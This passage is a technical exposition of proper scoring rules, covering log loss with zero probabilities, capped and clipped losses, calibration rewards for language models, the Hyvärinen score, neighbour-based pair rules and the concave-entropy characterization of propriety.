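$$\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_{p_i > 0} q_i - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

Equality requires $q_i = p_i$ for each of these outcomes. Their reported probabilities then sum to 1, so $q_i = 0$ for every other outcome. Log loss therefore remains strictly proper when true and reported probabilities may be zero, provided that the loss may be infinite.

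If the forecaster gives zero probability to something possible, her expected loss is infinite. With the original probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, this happens for the report $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, and it would still happen if the chance of rain were one in a million. But the loss grows slowly as her reported probability approaches zero. With the original 0.2 chance of rain, the rain term contributes 2.8 to her expected loss if she gives rain $10^{-6}$, and 46 if she gives it $10^{-100}$.

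### Why the honest forecaster's expected loss stays finite

An honest forecaster can also incur very large losses, but she rarely does. An outcome with probability $x$ contributes $-x \ln x$ to her expected loss, and this contribution approaches zero as $x$ does, because $x$ shrinks faster than $-\ln x$ grows.

| Probability $x$ | Loss if it happens | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
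| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.2303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.0461 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.0069 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 0.00001 |

No single outcome can contribute more than 0.368, the value of $-x\ln x$ at $x = 1/e$, to the honest forecaster's expected loss. With three outcomes, that expected loss is at most $\ln 3 = 1.099$, which it reaches when all three are equally likely. Dawid and colleagues call an entropy *regular* if it extends continuously to finite values when some probabilities are zero. A bounded loss always has a regular entropy, and they point out that log loss also has a regular entropy, although it is unbounded.

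A forecaster who reports the true probabilities therefore runs no risk of infinite loss. But if just one of a forecaster's thousand forecasts gave zero probability to what happened, her average loss is infinite, however good the other 999 were. Log loss also cannot rank two forecasters who have each made this mistake once.

### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this in a 1998 paper that derives the quadratic rule, essentially the Brier score, from four axioms. As McCutcheon quotes him, log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call something extremely improbable impossible. Selten's broader complaint concerns reports that contain no zeros at all. He calls a scoring rule *hypersensitive* if, for every distance $\delta > 0$ and every number $M > 0$, there are a truth $p$ and a report $q$ such that

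- every entry of $p$ and $q$ is above zero,
- the distance $\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}$ is at most $\delta$,
- the expected loss of $q$ exceeds that of the honest report by at least $M$.

Log loss fits this definition. Suppose the true chance of rain is 1%, and a forecaster reports $10^{-1000}$ and assigns the rest to dry weather. Her report is only 0.014 away from the true distribution, but its expected loss is about 23 higher than the honest report's. Lowering the reported chance of rain further toward zero raises the expected loss without limit and hardly changes the distance. This can't happen with the Brier score, because its extra expected loss equals the squared distance.

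Selten thought this sensitivity unreasonable because the choice between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$ can decide a comparison between two theories, yet we usually have no good theoretical grounds for choosing one over the other.

McCutcheon answers by distinguishing two kinds of small probability. The first is the probability of a rare exception to a few likely outcomes, such as a fair coin landing on its edge or flying off into space. Suppose the true probability of such exceptions is $10^{-5}$. A forecaster who gives them $10^{-10}$ raises her expected loss by only 0.0001, and one who gives them $10^{-50}$ raises it by 0.001. The increase becomes large only for a forecast as extreme as $10^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, which adds about 23,000. McCutcheon thinks so poor an estimate deserves that penalty.

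The second kind arises when there are very many outcomes and all of them are improbable. A knockout tournament with 64 players has $2^{63}$ possible sets of results, and the most likely one might have a probability of about $2^{-30}$. Nobody can judge such a small probability directly, but a forecaster can give a probability for each match in turn and multiply them, so she has grounds for preferring one tiny probability to another.

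McCutcheon argues that someone who really gives an event zero probability would bet against it at any odds, and would keep losing such bets without changing her mind. He considers an infinite loss reasonable for her. Any positive probability keeps the loss finite, and even a probability of one in a trillion gives a loss of only about 40 bits (27.6 nats) if the event happens.

The coin example is persuasive about averages, but Selten also worried about particular comparisons. If the coin lands on its edge, the theory that gave this $10^{-10}$ has a loss 11.5 higher than the theory that gave it $10^{-5}$, which is enough to erase a lead of 0.01 per toss built up over a thousand tosses. If $10^{-5}$ is correct, the chance of the coin landing on its edge within those thousand tosses is about 1%. Selten is right that this can happen, and anyone who compares theories on a short record should check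 whether a single rare event decided the result.

### Capping the loss

The obvious remedy is to cap the loss. Test designers did this by truncating Shuford and colleagues' rule. In *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests*, Rippey (1986) describes one such program and writes that the truncated function provides incentives for honest reporting.

A cap weakens those incentives for improbable outcomes. Suppose the designer caps the loss at $-\ln \varepsilon$, the loss for a reported probability of $\varepsilon$, and the forecaster may still report zero. Let rain have a true probability $p$ of at least $\varepsilon$. If she reports zero for rain and shares the freed probability among the other outcomes in proportion, two things change. When it rains, her loss rises from $-\ln p$ to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. When it does not, she had given the actual outcome more probability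 by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, so her loss falls by $-\ln(1-p)$. Her expected loss therefore changes by

$$p \left( \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln p \right) + (1 - p) \ln (1 - p).$$

If this expression is negative, reporting zero gives a lower expected loss than reporting $p$. For small $p$ the second term is close to $-p$, so the expression is negative when $p$ is below about $e\varepsilon \approx 2.7\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exact threshold is about 0.027. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it is about 0.0027.

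If the true probabilities are $(0.68, 0.30, 0.02)$, with rain last, and the cap is at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.7017. The report $(0.694, 0.306, 0)$ has a lower expected loss, 0.6957, because the loss on a rainy day is capped at $-\ln 0.01 = 4.605$. A forecaster who minimizes expected loss will therefore not report honestly, and may give rain zero probability although it rains one day in fifty. When the true probability of rain is below $\varepsilon$, the honest report already incurs the maximum loss if it rains, so she gains by moving that probability to the other outcomes.

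The uniqueness theorem already implied some failure of this kind, since the capped loss is local but not logarithmic. Raising the cap would not remove the problem. As $p$ shrinks, $\ln p$ falls below any fixed number, so some probability is always small enough to make zero the better report. The same is true if the designer leaves log loss unchanged for every positive report and sets a finite loss only for a report of exactly zero.

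A high enough cap makes the damage negligible. With one improbable outcome, the forecaster never saves more than about $\varepsilon$ by reporting zero. If the maximum loss is 100, reporting zero beats reporting the true probability only when that probability is below about $10^{-43}$, which is too small to matter for most purposes. But if the maximum is 4.6, a forecaster who believes a flood has a 2% chance expects a lower loss by reporting zero.

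Programmers often avoid the infinity in a different way, by adding a small constant inside the logarithm, so that the loss is $-\ln(q_i + \delta)$. This affects every report. The multiplier equations make $q_i + \delta$ proportional to $p_i$, and with $n$ outcomes the best report is

$$q_i = (1 + n\delta)\, p_i - \delta,$$

or zero for an outcome where this is negative, with a small adjustment to the others. With $\delta = 0.01$ and the usual weather probabilities, the forecaster should report $(0.505, 0.299, 0.196)$. With $\delta = 10^{-12}$, nobody would notice the difference.

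### Limiting the report

The designer can instead keep the loss unchanged and forbid reported probabilities below $\varepsilon$. If every true probability is at least $\varepsilon$, the honest report is still allowed, and it still has the lowest expected loss because the rule only removes alternatives. If the true probability of rain is below $\varepsilon$, the forecaster's best choice is to report $\varepsilon$ for rain and divide the rest among the other outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. Her report then shows only that she thinks the chance of rain is at most $\varepsilon$.

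The remedies differ most for improbable outcomes. The table shows the best report for rain when rain is one of three outcomes, the other two are fairly likely, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01.

| True probability of rain | Loss capped, zero allowed | Constant added inside the logarithm | Reports below 0.01 forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
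| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The cap and the limit have the same largest loss, 4.605, but only the cap lets a forecaster report zero and move the freed probability to other outcomes. The limit also has a drawback, because a forecaster who rightly believes that rain is impossible must still give it a probability of 0.01, which raises her loss by 0.01 every time.

On yes-or-no questions, a program can get the same result by *clipping*, which means accepting any number but treating reports below $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ and reports above $1 - \varepsilon$ as $1 - \varepsilon$. Both ends must be clipped to satisfy the symmetry condition for two outcomes. Clipping sets the function $h$ to zero near 0 and near 1 and leaves it at one in between, so $h$ remains symmetric. A cap breaks the symmetry because it sets $h$ to zero only near 0. The clipped loss is proper but not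 strictly proper, because all reports below $\varepsilon$ receive the same loss.

A limit also meets Selten's objection. Applying $\ln t \le t - 1$ to the ratios $p_i / q_i$ gives

$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i} - 1 \;=\; \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}.$$

If every $q_i$ is at least $\varepsilon$, the right side is at most the squared distance divided by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a report within 0.01 of the truth raises the expected loss by at most 0.1.

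### Limits on a forecasting site and in training

Metaculus limits forecasts to probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the lowest possible Baseline score on a yes-or-no question is therefore −897, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast would score 100. The limit has very little effect on users' average scores. Someone who believes an event has a one in 10,000 chance has to enter 0.1%, which lowers their score by about a tenth of a point on average.

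Reports near the limit still carry a heavy penalty when they are wrong. The FAQ compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The more extreme one improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't, so a user expects to gain by choosing it only if she is more than about 99.6% sure.

For questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus adds a uniform density of height 0.01 to every forecast. According to the FAQ, the resulting score is proper, which is true of the density after the addition. If the site adds the uniform density after a user submits her forecast, it acts like the constant inside the logarithm, and she gets the best expected score by submitting a density slightly more concentrated than the one she believes.

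Rounding can also create unintended zeros. Softmax always gives positive probabilities in exact arithmetic, but with $z = (200, 0, 0)$ the probability of snow is about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The log loss on a snowy day is then computed as infinite, when it should be 200. A program avoids this by subtracting the largest entry of $z$ from every entry and calculating the loss directly from the differences, without first computing the probabilities.

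Researchers who use rewards to train language models to state probabilities mostly clip the forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) clips them to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst log reward is about −6.9, and acknowledges that this penalises extreme overconfidence less than the full rule would. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limits, but its printed formula still gives a reward of minus infinity for a wrong answer stated with full confidence. When the model also chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts, it may gain by choosing a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier reward to a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, and proves that the total is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With a log reward instead, a model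 whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would do better to give a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. The paper shows that no finite bonus rules out such incentives entirely while the log reward is unbounded. With clipping at 0.001, a bonus of 6.9 would be enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward with an unlimited penalty for full confidence in a wrong answer but a finite value for zero confidence in a right one, and shows that the model still does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating the true probability that it is correct.

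## Continuous outcomes and scores that look near the outcome

Tomorrow's temperature can take any value in a range, so the forecaster reports a density $q(x)$ instead of a list of probabilities. A local loss is now a function $s(x, q(x))$ of the observed temperature $x$ and the height of her curve there. Her expected loss is an integral weighted by the true density:

$$\int p(x)\, s(x, q(x))\, dx.$$

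For a continuous outcome, log loss is $-\ln q(x)$, where $q$ is the forecast density and $x$ is the observed value. It can be negative because a density can exceed one. If a forecaster's density at the observed temperature is 4 per degree, the loss is $-\ln 4 \approx -1.386$.

The usual reference for the uniqueness theorem in this setting is José Bernardo's *Expected information as expected utility* (1979). Among smooth local losses, only log loss makes the true density the best report, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the outcome. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* derives this result with a multiplier, then extends the analysis to losses that may also depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome.

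### Varying a density

Start from some report and add a small function $\delta q(x)$ to it, positive where the curve rises and negative where it falls. Mathematicians call this a *variation*. The area under the curve has to stay at one, so the variation must integrate to zero. For example, the forecaster might lower her curve slightly around 15 degrees and raise it by the same area around 12. Her expected loss changes by about

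$$\int p(x)\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial q}(x, q(x))\; \delta q(x)\, dx.$$

The factor in front of $\delta q$ corresponds to the products $p_i f'(q_i)$ for separate outcomes, so at the best report it has the same value at every temperature. Call that value $-\lambda$. Honest reporting requires this at $q = p$, so

$$-q\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial q} = \lambda.$$

If $\lambda$ is the same for every true density, dividing by $q$ and integrating gives

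$$s(x, q) = a(x) - \lambda \ln q,$$

where $a(x)$ can be any function of the outcome, like the constants $a_i$ for separate outcomes.

Waghmare and Ziegel reach the same equation without a multiplier. They start from a general theorem that a proper loss is the gradient of its entropy, up to a constant for each report. For a local loss, that gradient is $s + q\,\partial s/\partial q$, which differs from $s$ by a constant only if $q\,\partial s/\partial q$ has the same value at every $x$.

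### What the class of densities must contain

To show that $\lambda$ is the same for every true density, take two densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a third that equals $p_1$ at 12 degrees and $p_2$ at 15 degrees. By the equation at 12 degrees, the third density has the same multiplier as $p_1$, and by the equation at 15 degrees, it has the same multiplier as $p_2$, so all three multipliers are equal. The argument works if, for any two points and any two positive heights, the class contains a density with those heights at those points. Unlike two probabilities, two heights can take any positive values together, because a density can be very tall over a very short interval. The remaining probability is spread over the rest of the range, so the two-outcome exception has no counterpart for densities.

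A narrower class can admit other losses. Suppose that truths and reports are all normal densities with variance 1, and only the mean $m$ is unknown. The height of the curve at $x$ then determines the distance $|x - m|$:

$$|x - m| = \sqrt{-2 \ln \left( q(x) \sqrt{2\pi} \right)}.$$

The absolute error is therefore a local loss on this class. It is also strictly proper there, because the expected distance is smallest when $m$ is the true mean. But it is not a logarithm plus a function of $x$. The theorem concerns losses that are strictly proper on a rich class of densities, so it does not automatically apply to a parametric model.

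### Changing the units

A density depends on the units. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast covers 1.8 times as many degrees, so the curve is lower by a factor of 1.8 and the log loss is higher by $\ln 1.8 = 0.588$. In general, let $\bar{x} = \gamma(x)$ be the outcome on a new scale, with $\gamma$ smooth and increasing. The density on that scale is $q(x)/\gamma'(x)$, and

$$-\ln \bar{q}(\bar{x}) = -\ln q(x) + \ln \gamma'(x).$$

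The added term depends only on the outcome, so it is one of the functions $a(x)$ that the theorem allows. The best report and the divergence of any other report stay the same, even if the new scale is nonlinear, such as the logarithm of wind speed. Two log losses are comparable only if they use the same units.

### Losses that depend on derivatives

Bernardo argued for locality on the grounds that a scientist's conclusions should be judged by "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value" (quoted in Ehm and Gneiting, 2012, *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*). That probability depends on the shape of the reported density $q$ near the outcome as well as its value there. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* calls a loss local of order $m$ if it depends on the report only through the values of $q$ and its first $m$ derivatives at the outcome. Log loss uses only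 the value of $q$, so it has order zero.

For a loss of order two, write $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the rates at which $s$ changes with $q$, $q'$ and $q''$. A variation of the curve also changes its derivatives, so the expected loss changes by about

$$\int p \left( s_0\, \delta q + s_1\, \delta q' + s_2\, \delta q'' \right) dx.$$

Integration by parts removes the derivatives of $\delta q$. For example,

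$$\int p\, s_1\, \delta q'\, dx = -\int (p\, s_1)'\, \delta q\, dx,$$

provided $p\, s_1\, \delta q$ vanishes at both ends of the range. Once every term contains $\delta q$ itself, the factor in front of it must be constant, as before. At $q = p$ this gives

$$-q\, s_0 + (q\, s_1)' - (q\, s_2)'' = \lambda.$$

Higher orders add terms with alternating signs. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* abbreviates the left side as $\mathcal{L}s$, so the condition is $\mathcal{L}s = \lambda$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is again the same for every density if the class contains a density with any chosen height and derivatives at any two points.

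The operator $\mathcal{L}$ is linear, and $-\lambda \ln q$ satisfies the equation. Subtracting it from any other solution with the same $\lambda$ leaves a loss $r$ with $\mathcal{L}r = 0$. Every solution therefore has the form

$$s = -\lambda \ln q + r, \qquad \mathcal{L}r = 0,$$

which is a multiple of log loss plus a rule whose multiplier is zero. At order zero, the equation $\mathcal{L}r = 0$ allows only functions of $x$. At order two it has many other solutions.

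### Why a zero multiplier removes the normalising constant

When the multiplier is zero, a small change in the permitted total does not help the forecaster. In fact, multiplying the whole curve by a constant leaves the loss $r$ unchanged.

To see why, let $H(p) = \int p\, r(x, p)\, dx$ for any positive curve $p$, whatever its area. Replace $p$ by $cp$ and raise $c$ slightly. This changes both the weights and the report. The change in the report has no first-order effect, because with a zero multiplier the honest report is a flat point even when the total can vary. Only the change in the weights counts, so

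$$\frac{d}{dc} H(cp) = \int p\, r(x, cp)\, dx = \frac{H(cp)}{c}.$$

It follows that $H(cp) = c\,H(p)$. By the same reasoning, $r(x, p)$ is the rate at which $H$ changes as the curve rises at $x$. Doubling the curve doubles $H$, so adding a small bump to $2p$ changes $H$ twice as much as adding half that bump to $p$. The rate is therefore the same for both curves, so $r(x, 2p) = r(x, p)$. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* proves the result with operator algebra.

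For energy-based models and others with an intractable normalising constant, we can therefore calculate $r$ from the unnormalised weights alone. Such a rule recovers the true density only up to a constant factor, which we can then find because the density must integrate to 1.

### Only even orders

No proper loss has order exactly one, and Ehm and Gneiting's proof is short. With $s_2 = 0$ the condition is $-q\, s_0 + (q\, s_1)' = \lambda$. Expanding the derivative produces a term in $q''$, multiplied by $q$ and by the second derivative of $s$ with respect to $q'$. A curve with a given height and slope at a point can have any curvature there, so that coefficient must be zero. Hence $s = A(x, q) + B(x, q)\, q'$. Substituting this leaves

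$$-q\, \frac{\partial A}{\partial q} + q' B + q\, \frac{\partial B}{\partial x} = \lambda.$$

The slope $q'$ can also take any value, so $B = 0$, and $A$ is a multiple of log loss plus a function of $x$. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* extends this result to every odd order when the multiplier is zero, and constructs scoring rules of every positive even order.

### The rules of order two

Ehm and Gneiting approach order two from the entropy. Let $u = q'/q$ be the slope of $\ln q$, and choose any smooth concave function $K$. The loss is

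$$s = K(u) - u K'(u) - \frac{d}{dx} K'(u).$$

The last term contains $q''$, so the order is two, and a constant factor in $q$ cancels from $u$. Let $w = p'/p$ be the corresponding slope for the truth. Integrating the last term by parts turns the expected loss into

$$\int p \left[\, K(u) + (w - u) K'(u) \,\right] dx.$$

The bracket is the height at $w$ of the tangent to $K$ at $u$. A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so the bracket is at least $K(w)$, its value for the honest report. If $K$ is strictly concave, a tie requires $u = w$ everywhere. Then $\ln q$ and $\ln p$ differ by a constant, which must be zero because both densities integrate to 1, so $q = p$.

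Ehm and Gneiting also prove a converse, that every sufficiently regular proper loss of order two is a multiple of log loss plus a term of this form, where $K$ may also depend on $x$. The densities in their class are positive and have four continuous derivatives, and their tails fall faster than any power of $x$. The ratio of each of those derivatives to the density grows no faster than some power of $x$. The class includes all normal and logistic densities and their mixtures.

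### The Hyvärinen score for a normal forecast

The simplest choice, $K(u) = -\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$, gives the *Hyvärinen score*:

$$s = (\ln q)'' + \tfrac{1}{2} \left( (\ln q)' \right)^2 = \frac{q''}{q} - \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{q'}{q} \right)^2.$$

Aapo Hyvärinen introduced it in 2005 to fit models with unknown normalising constants. Its divergence is half the expected squared gap between $u$ and $w$. Statisticians call the slope of a log density its "score", so they call the method *score matching*.

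Suppose the forecaster reports a normal density with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The slope of $\ln q$ at $x$ is $-(x - m)/v$, and its second derivative is $-1/v$. The two losses are

$$\text{log loss: } \tfrac{1}{2} \ln(2\pi v) + \frac{(x - m)^2}{2v}, \qquad \text{Hyvärinen: } -\frac{1}{v} + \frac{(x - m)^2}{2v^2}.$$

If the truth is the standard normal density, $(x - m)^2$ has expectation $1 + m^2$, and the expected losses are

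$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln(2\pi v) + \frac{1 + m^2}{2v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{1}{v} + \frac{1 + m^2}{2v^2}.$$

For any $v$, both losses are smallest at $m = 0$. There, the derivative with respect to $v$ is $(v - 1)/(2v^2)$ for the first loss and $(v - 1)/v^3$ for the second. Both derivatives are negative below $v = 1$ and positive above it, so both losses are smallest at the true density, $m = 0$ and $v = 1$.

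| Report | Expected log loss | Excess over honest | Expected Hyvärinen score | Excess over honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 0$, $v = 1$ | 1.419 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| $m = 0$, $v = 0.5$ | 1.572 | 0.153 | 0 | 0.500 |
| $m = 0$, $v = 2$ | 1.516 | 0.097 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| $m = 0$, $v = 10$ | 2.120 | 0.701 | −0.095 | 0.405 |
| $m = 1$, $v = 2$ | 1.766 | 0.347 | −0.250 | 0.250 |

The two losses can rank imperfect reports differently. The report with $m = 0$ and $v = 0.5$ does better than the one with $m = 1$ and $v = 2$ under log loss, but worse under the Hyvärinen score. As $v$ shrinks, the log loss grows like $1/v$ and the Hyvärinen score like $1/v^2$, so the Hyvärinen score penalizes overconfidence more. It penalizes vagueness less, because its excess never passes 0.5 however large $v$ becomes, while the log excess grows without limit. A combination of the two losses therefore cannot include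 a negative multiple of log loss, because a sufficiently vague report would then score better than the honest one.

Ehm and Gneiting's weather data show the effect of overconfidence. They compared two methods of turning five runs of a weather model into a density for temperature, using 23,691 forecasts for the Pacific Northwest between April and June 2000. One method did slightly better than the other under log loss (an average of 2.486 against 2.502), the Hyvärinen score and three other proper scores. A normal density with the mean and variance of the five raw runs did far worse, with an average log loss of 21.4 and an average Hyvärinen score of about 11,400, on a scale twice the one used here. This is probably because the five runs sometimes nearly agreed, which made $v$ tiny. To reduce sensitivity to outliers, Ehm and Gneiting suggest $K(u) = -\ln \cosh u$, which falls only linearly for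 large slopes.

### The ends of the range

Each integration by parts assumed that nothing was left over at the ends of the range. For the Hyvärinen score, *Proper Local Scoring Rules* gives the condition

$$p(x) \left( \frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} - \frac{q'(x)}{q(x)} \right) \to 0 \quad \text{at both ends},$$

for every truth $p$ and report $q$ in the class. Normal densities satisfy it, because their tails shrink much faster than the slopes of their logarithms grow.

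Exponential densities fail the condition at $x = 0$, where the density is at its highest and the two slopes differ. Suppose the forecaster reports $q(x) = \theta e^{-\theta x}$ for the waiting time until the next storm. The slope of $\ln q$ is $-\theta$ everywhere and its second derivative is zero, so the Hyvärinen score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ however long the wait is. Her best report is therefore a $\theta$ as close to zero as possible, whatever she believes.

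*Proper Local Scoring Rules* repairs this by applying the Hyvärinen formula to $\ln x$, which has no finite endpoint. In terms of the original waiting time, the new loss is

$$x^2 \left[ \frac{q''}{q} - \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{q'}{q} \right)^2 \right] + 2x\, \frac{q'}{q} + \frac{1}{2},$$

and for the exponential report it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 x^2 - 2\theta x + \tfrac{1}{2}$. If the true rate is 1, $x$ has mean 1 and $x^2$ has mean 2, so the expected loss is $\theta^2 - 2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}$, with its minimum at $\theta = 1$. A curved change of scale therefore gives a different rule of order two, whereas it only adds a function of the outcome to log loss.

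The repaired rule's divergence weights the squared gap between slopes by $x^2$, which is zero at the endpoint that caused the problem. Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula (2026), in *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains*, study such weights for convex regions in any number of dimensions and state the boundary conditions under which the weighted loss is strictly proper. They also tested weights that shrink towards the boundary, using a truncated normal model and a Dirichlet model. For each model, one of their two weights had the lowest median error of all methods compared in at least 42 of 50 settings.

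Gaps inside the range cause a different problem. Ehm and Gneiting, adapting an example by Huber, consider densities that equal zero at the origin and have one hump on each side. Shifting probability from one hump to the other multiplies each hump by a constant and leaves the slope of $\ln q$ unchanged. Densities that differ only in this way get the same Hyvärinen score, so the score is no longer strictly proper. Densities that are positive everywhere avoid an exact tie but can come very close to one. Suppose the true density is an equal mixture of two normal densities with variance 1, centered at −5 and 5, and a forecaster gives the right-hand one 90% of the weight. Her excess log loss is 0.511, but her excess Hyvärinen score is only about 0.000008.

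### Neighbouring outcomes

Separate outcomes have no derivatives, so Dawid and colleagues let the loss depend on the probabilities of outcomes that the designer has declared to be neighbours. For outcomes in a row, their *pair scoring rule* uses only the ratios of adjacent probabilities. One version is

$$L(q, i) = \sqrt{\frac{q_{i-1}}{q_i}} + \sqrt{\frac{q_{i+1}}{q_i}},$$

without the missing term at either end of the row.

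Put the three kinds of weather in the order dry, snow, rain. The ratio of snow to dry enters the expected loss through

$$p_1 t + \frac{p_2}{t}, \qquad t = \sqrt{q_2/q_1},$$

which is smallest when $t^2 = p_2/p_1$. The best report therefore has the true ratio of snow to dry, and in the same way the true ratio of rain to snow. The honest report $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ has an expected loss of 1.264, and so does $(5, 3, 2)$. The report $(1, 1, 1)$, which beat the honest one under log loss, has an expected loss of 1.3.

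The pair rule is closely related to the Hyvärinen score. Apply the same formula to a density, comparing $q(x)$ with its values a small distance $r$ to either side:

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(x - r)}{q(x)}} + \sqrt{\frac{q(x + r)}{q(x)}} \approx 2 + \frac{r^2}{2} \left[ (\ln q)'' + \tfrac{1}{2} \left( (\ln q)' \right)^2 \right].$$

The expression in brackets is the Hyvärinen score. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already derived score matching as a limit of this kind. Shetty and colleagues show that changing the size and shape of the neighbourhoods produces the weights described above.

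Dawid and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every smooth proper loss based on neighbours is a multiple of log loss plus a rule that does not depend on the total, just as for densities. The theorem requires enough outcomes that are not near one another. If no outcome has a neighbour, this condition becomes the usual requirement of at least three outcomes. In their counterexample, dry and snow are neighbours and rain has no neighbour. The loss is $(1 - q_1 - q_2)^2$ if it is dry or snows and $(1 - q_3)^2$ if it rains. This loss is proper because it is a squared loss for whether it will rain, but it contains no logarithm and depends on the total.

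Counting fish shows what a rule based on ratios can save. A biologist makes $c$ catches in a lake, tagging each fish and putting it back. If the lake holds $N$ fish, the number of times a given fish is caught is roughly a Poisson variable with mean $\theta = c/N$. The biologist has no record of the fish never caught, so the data follow a Poisson distribution restricted to counts of at least one. Its normalising constant depends on $\theta$, and maximum likelihood leads to an equation with no explicit solution. The ratio of adjacent probabilities is simply $\theta/(x + 1)$, and one choice of pair rule gives the estimate

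$$\tilde{\theta} = \frac{c - f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of different fish caught and $f_1$ the number caught exactly once. Suppose 100 catches yield 50 fish caught once, 17 caught twice, 4 caught three times and 1 caught four times. Then $n = 72$, $\tilde{\theta} = 50/72 = 0.694$, and the estimated population is 144. Maximum likelihood gives about 143.

The same idea works for black-and-white images if two images count as neighbours when they differ in a single pixel. There are $2^{100}$ possible 100-pixel images, but computing the probability that one pixel is black, given the others, requires the weights of only two. Adding the log losses of these conditional probabilities over all pixels gives the negative logarithm of Julian Besag's 1975 *pseudo-likelihood*, and adding their Brier scores gives *ratio matching*. Both are strictly proper if every image has positive probability,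 because the conditional probabilities then determine the whole distribution.

Nagai and Yano (2026), in *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, cover all these rules with one formula. They take a concave function $h$ and a linear operation $M$ on the density, such as differentiation or a shift by one place, and let $y = Mq/q$. The loss is

$$h(y) - y\, h'(y) + M^* h'(y),$$

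where $M^*$ is the operation that takes the place of integration by parts. For differentiation, $M^*$ is minus the derivative, and the formula becomes Ehm and Gneiting's. For a shift forward, $M^*$ is a shift back, and the result is the pair rule. The tangent-line argument proves propriety in every case, and the loss is strictly proper if $h$ is strictly concave and $Mq/q$ determines $q$ within the model.

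## Proper scoring rules that are not logarithms

With three or more outcomes, a local loss that recovers the true probabilities must be logarithmic. If the loss may depend on all the reported probabilities, every concave function of the probabilities produces a proper loss, and every proper loss comes from such a function.

### Each report as a plane

The two-outcome case is the easiest to draw. When the forecaster gives snow a probability of 0.3 under the squared loss, she loses 0.49 if it snows and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the true probability of snow is $p$, her expected loss is $0.49p + 0.09(1-p)$, so its graph against $p$ is a straight line from 0.09 at $p = 0$ to 0.49 at $p = 1$. Every other reported probability has its own line.

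A forecaster who reports the true probability $p$ has an expected loss of $p(1 - p)$, a concave curve with a maximum of 0.25. The expected loss from reporting 0.3 is a straight line in $p$ that touches this curve at $p = 0.3$, where both equal 0.21, and lies above it everywhere else. Reporting 0.3 therefore gives a higher expected loss than reporting the true probability, unless the true probability is 0.3, in which case no other report does better.

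With three outcomes, the possible true distributions form a triangle whose corners represent certainty of dry weather, snow and rain. The expected loss of a fixed report is a plane over the triangle, and its heights at the corners are the three losses $L(q, 1)$, $L(q, 2)$ and $L(q, 3)$. The entropy $H(p)$, the expected loss of the honest report, is a dome over the same triangle. The loss is proper if each report's plane is a *supporting plane* of the dome, meaning that it touches the dome directly above that report and never passes below the dome.

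### The theorem and its proof

A function $H$ is *concave* if its value at a mixture of two distributions is at least the same mixture of its values. It is strictly concave if the value at the mixture is always larger when the two distributions differ. For finitely many outcomes and finite losses, the theorem runs as follows. A loss $L$ is proper exactly when there is a concave function $H$ such that, for every report $q$,

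$$\sum_i p_i L(q, i) \ge H(p) \ \text{ for all } p, \quad \text{with equality at } p = q.$$

It is strictly proper exactly when $H$ is strictly concave.

Suppose first that $L$ is proper, and let $H(p)$ be its entropy. The displayed condition is then just the definition of propriety. To see that $H$ is concave, mix two truths $p$ and $p'$ into $m = tp + (1 - t)p'$. The plane of the report $m$ has height $H(m)$ at $m$. Since it is a plane, that height is also the mixture of its heights at $p$ and $p'$, which are at least $H(p)$ and $H(p')$. Hence

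$$H(m) \ge t H(p) + (1 - t) H(p').$$

For example, an equal mixture of $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ gives the usual weather probabilities, $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Under the Brier score, the two distributions have entropies of 0.34 and 0.62, which average 0.48, and the mixture has an entropy of 0.62. A forecaster therefore expects a loss of 0.48 if she will learn which of the two distributions holds before she reports, and 0.62 if she won't.

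Conversely, suppose the planes support a concave $H$. Equality holds at $p = q$, so the honest report has expected loss $H(p)$, and by the inequality no other report has a lower expected loss.

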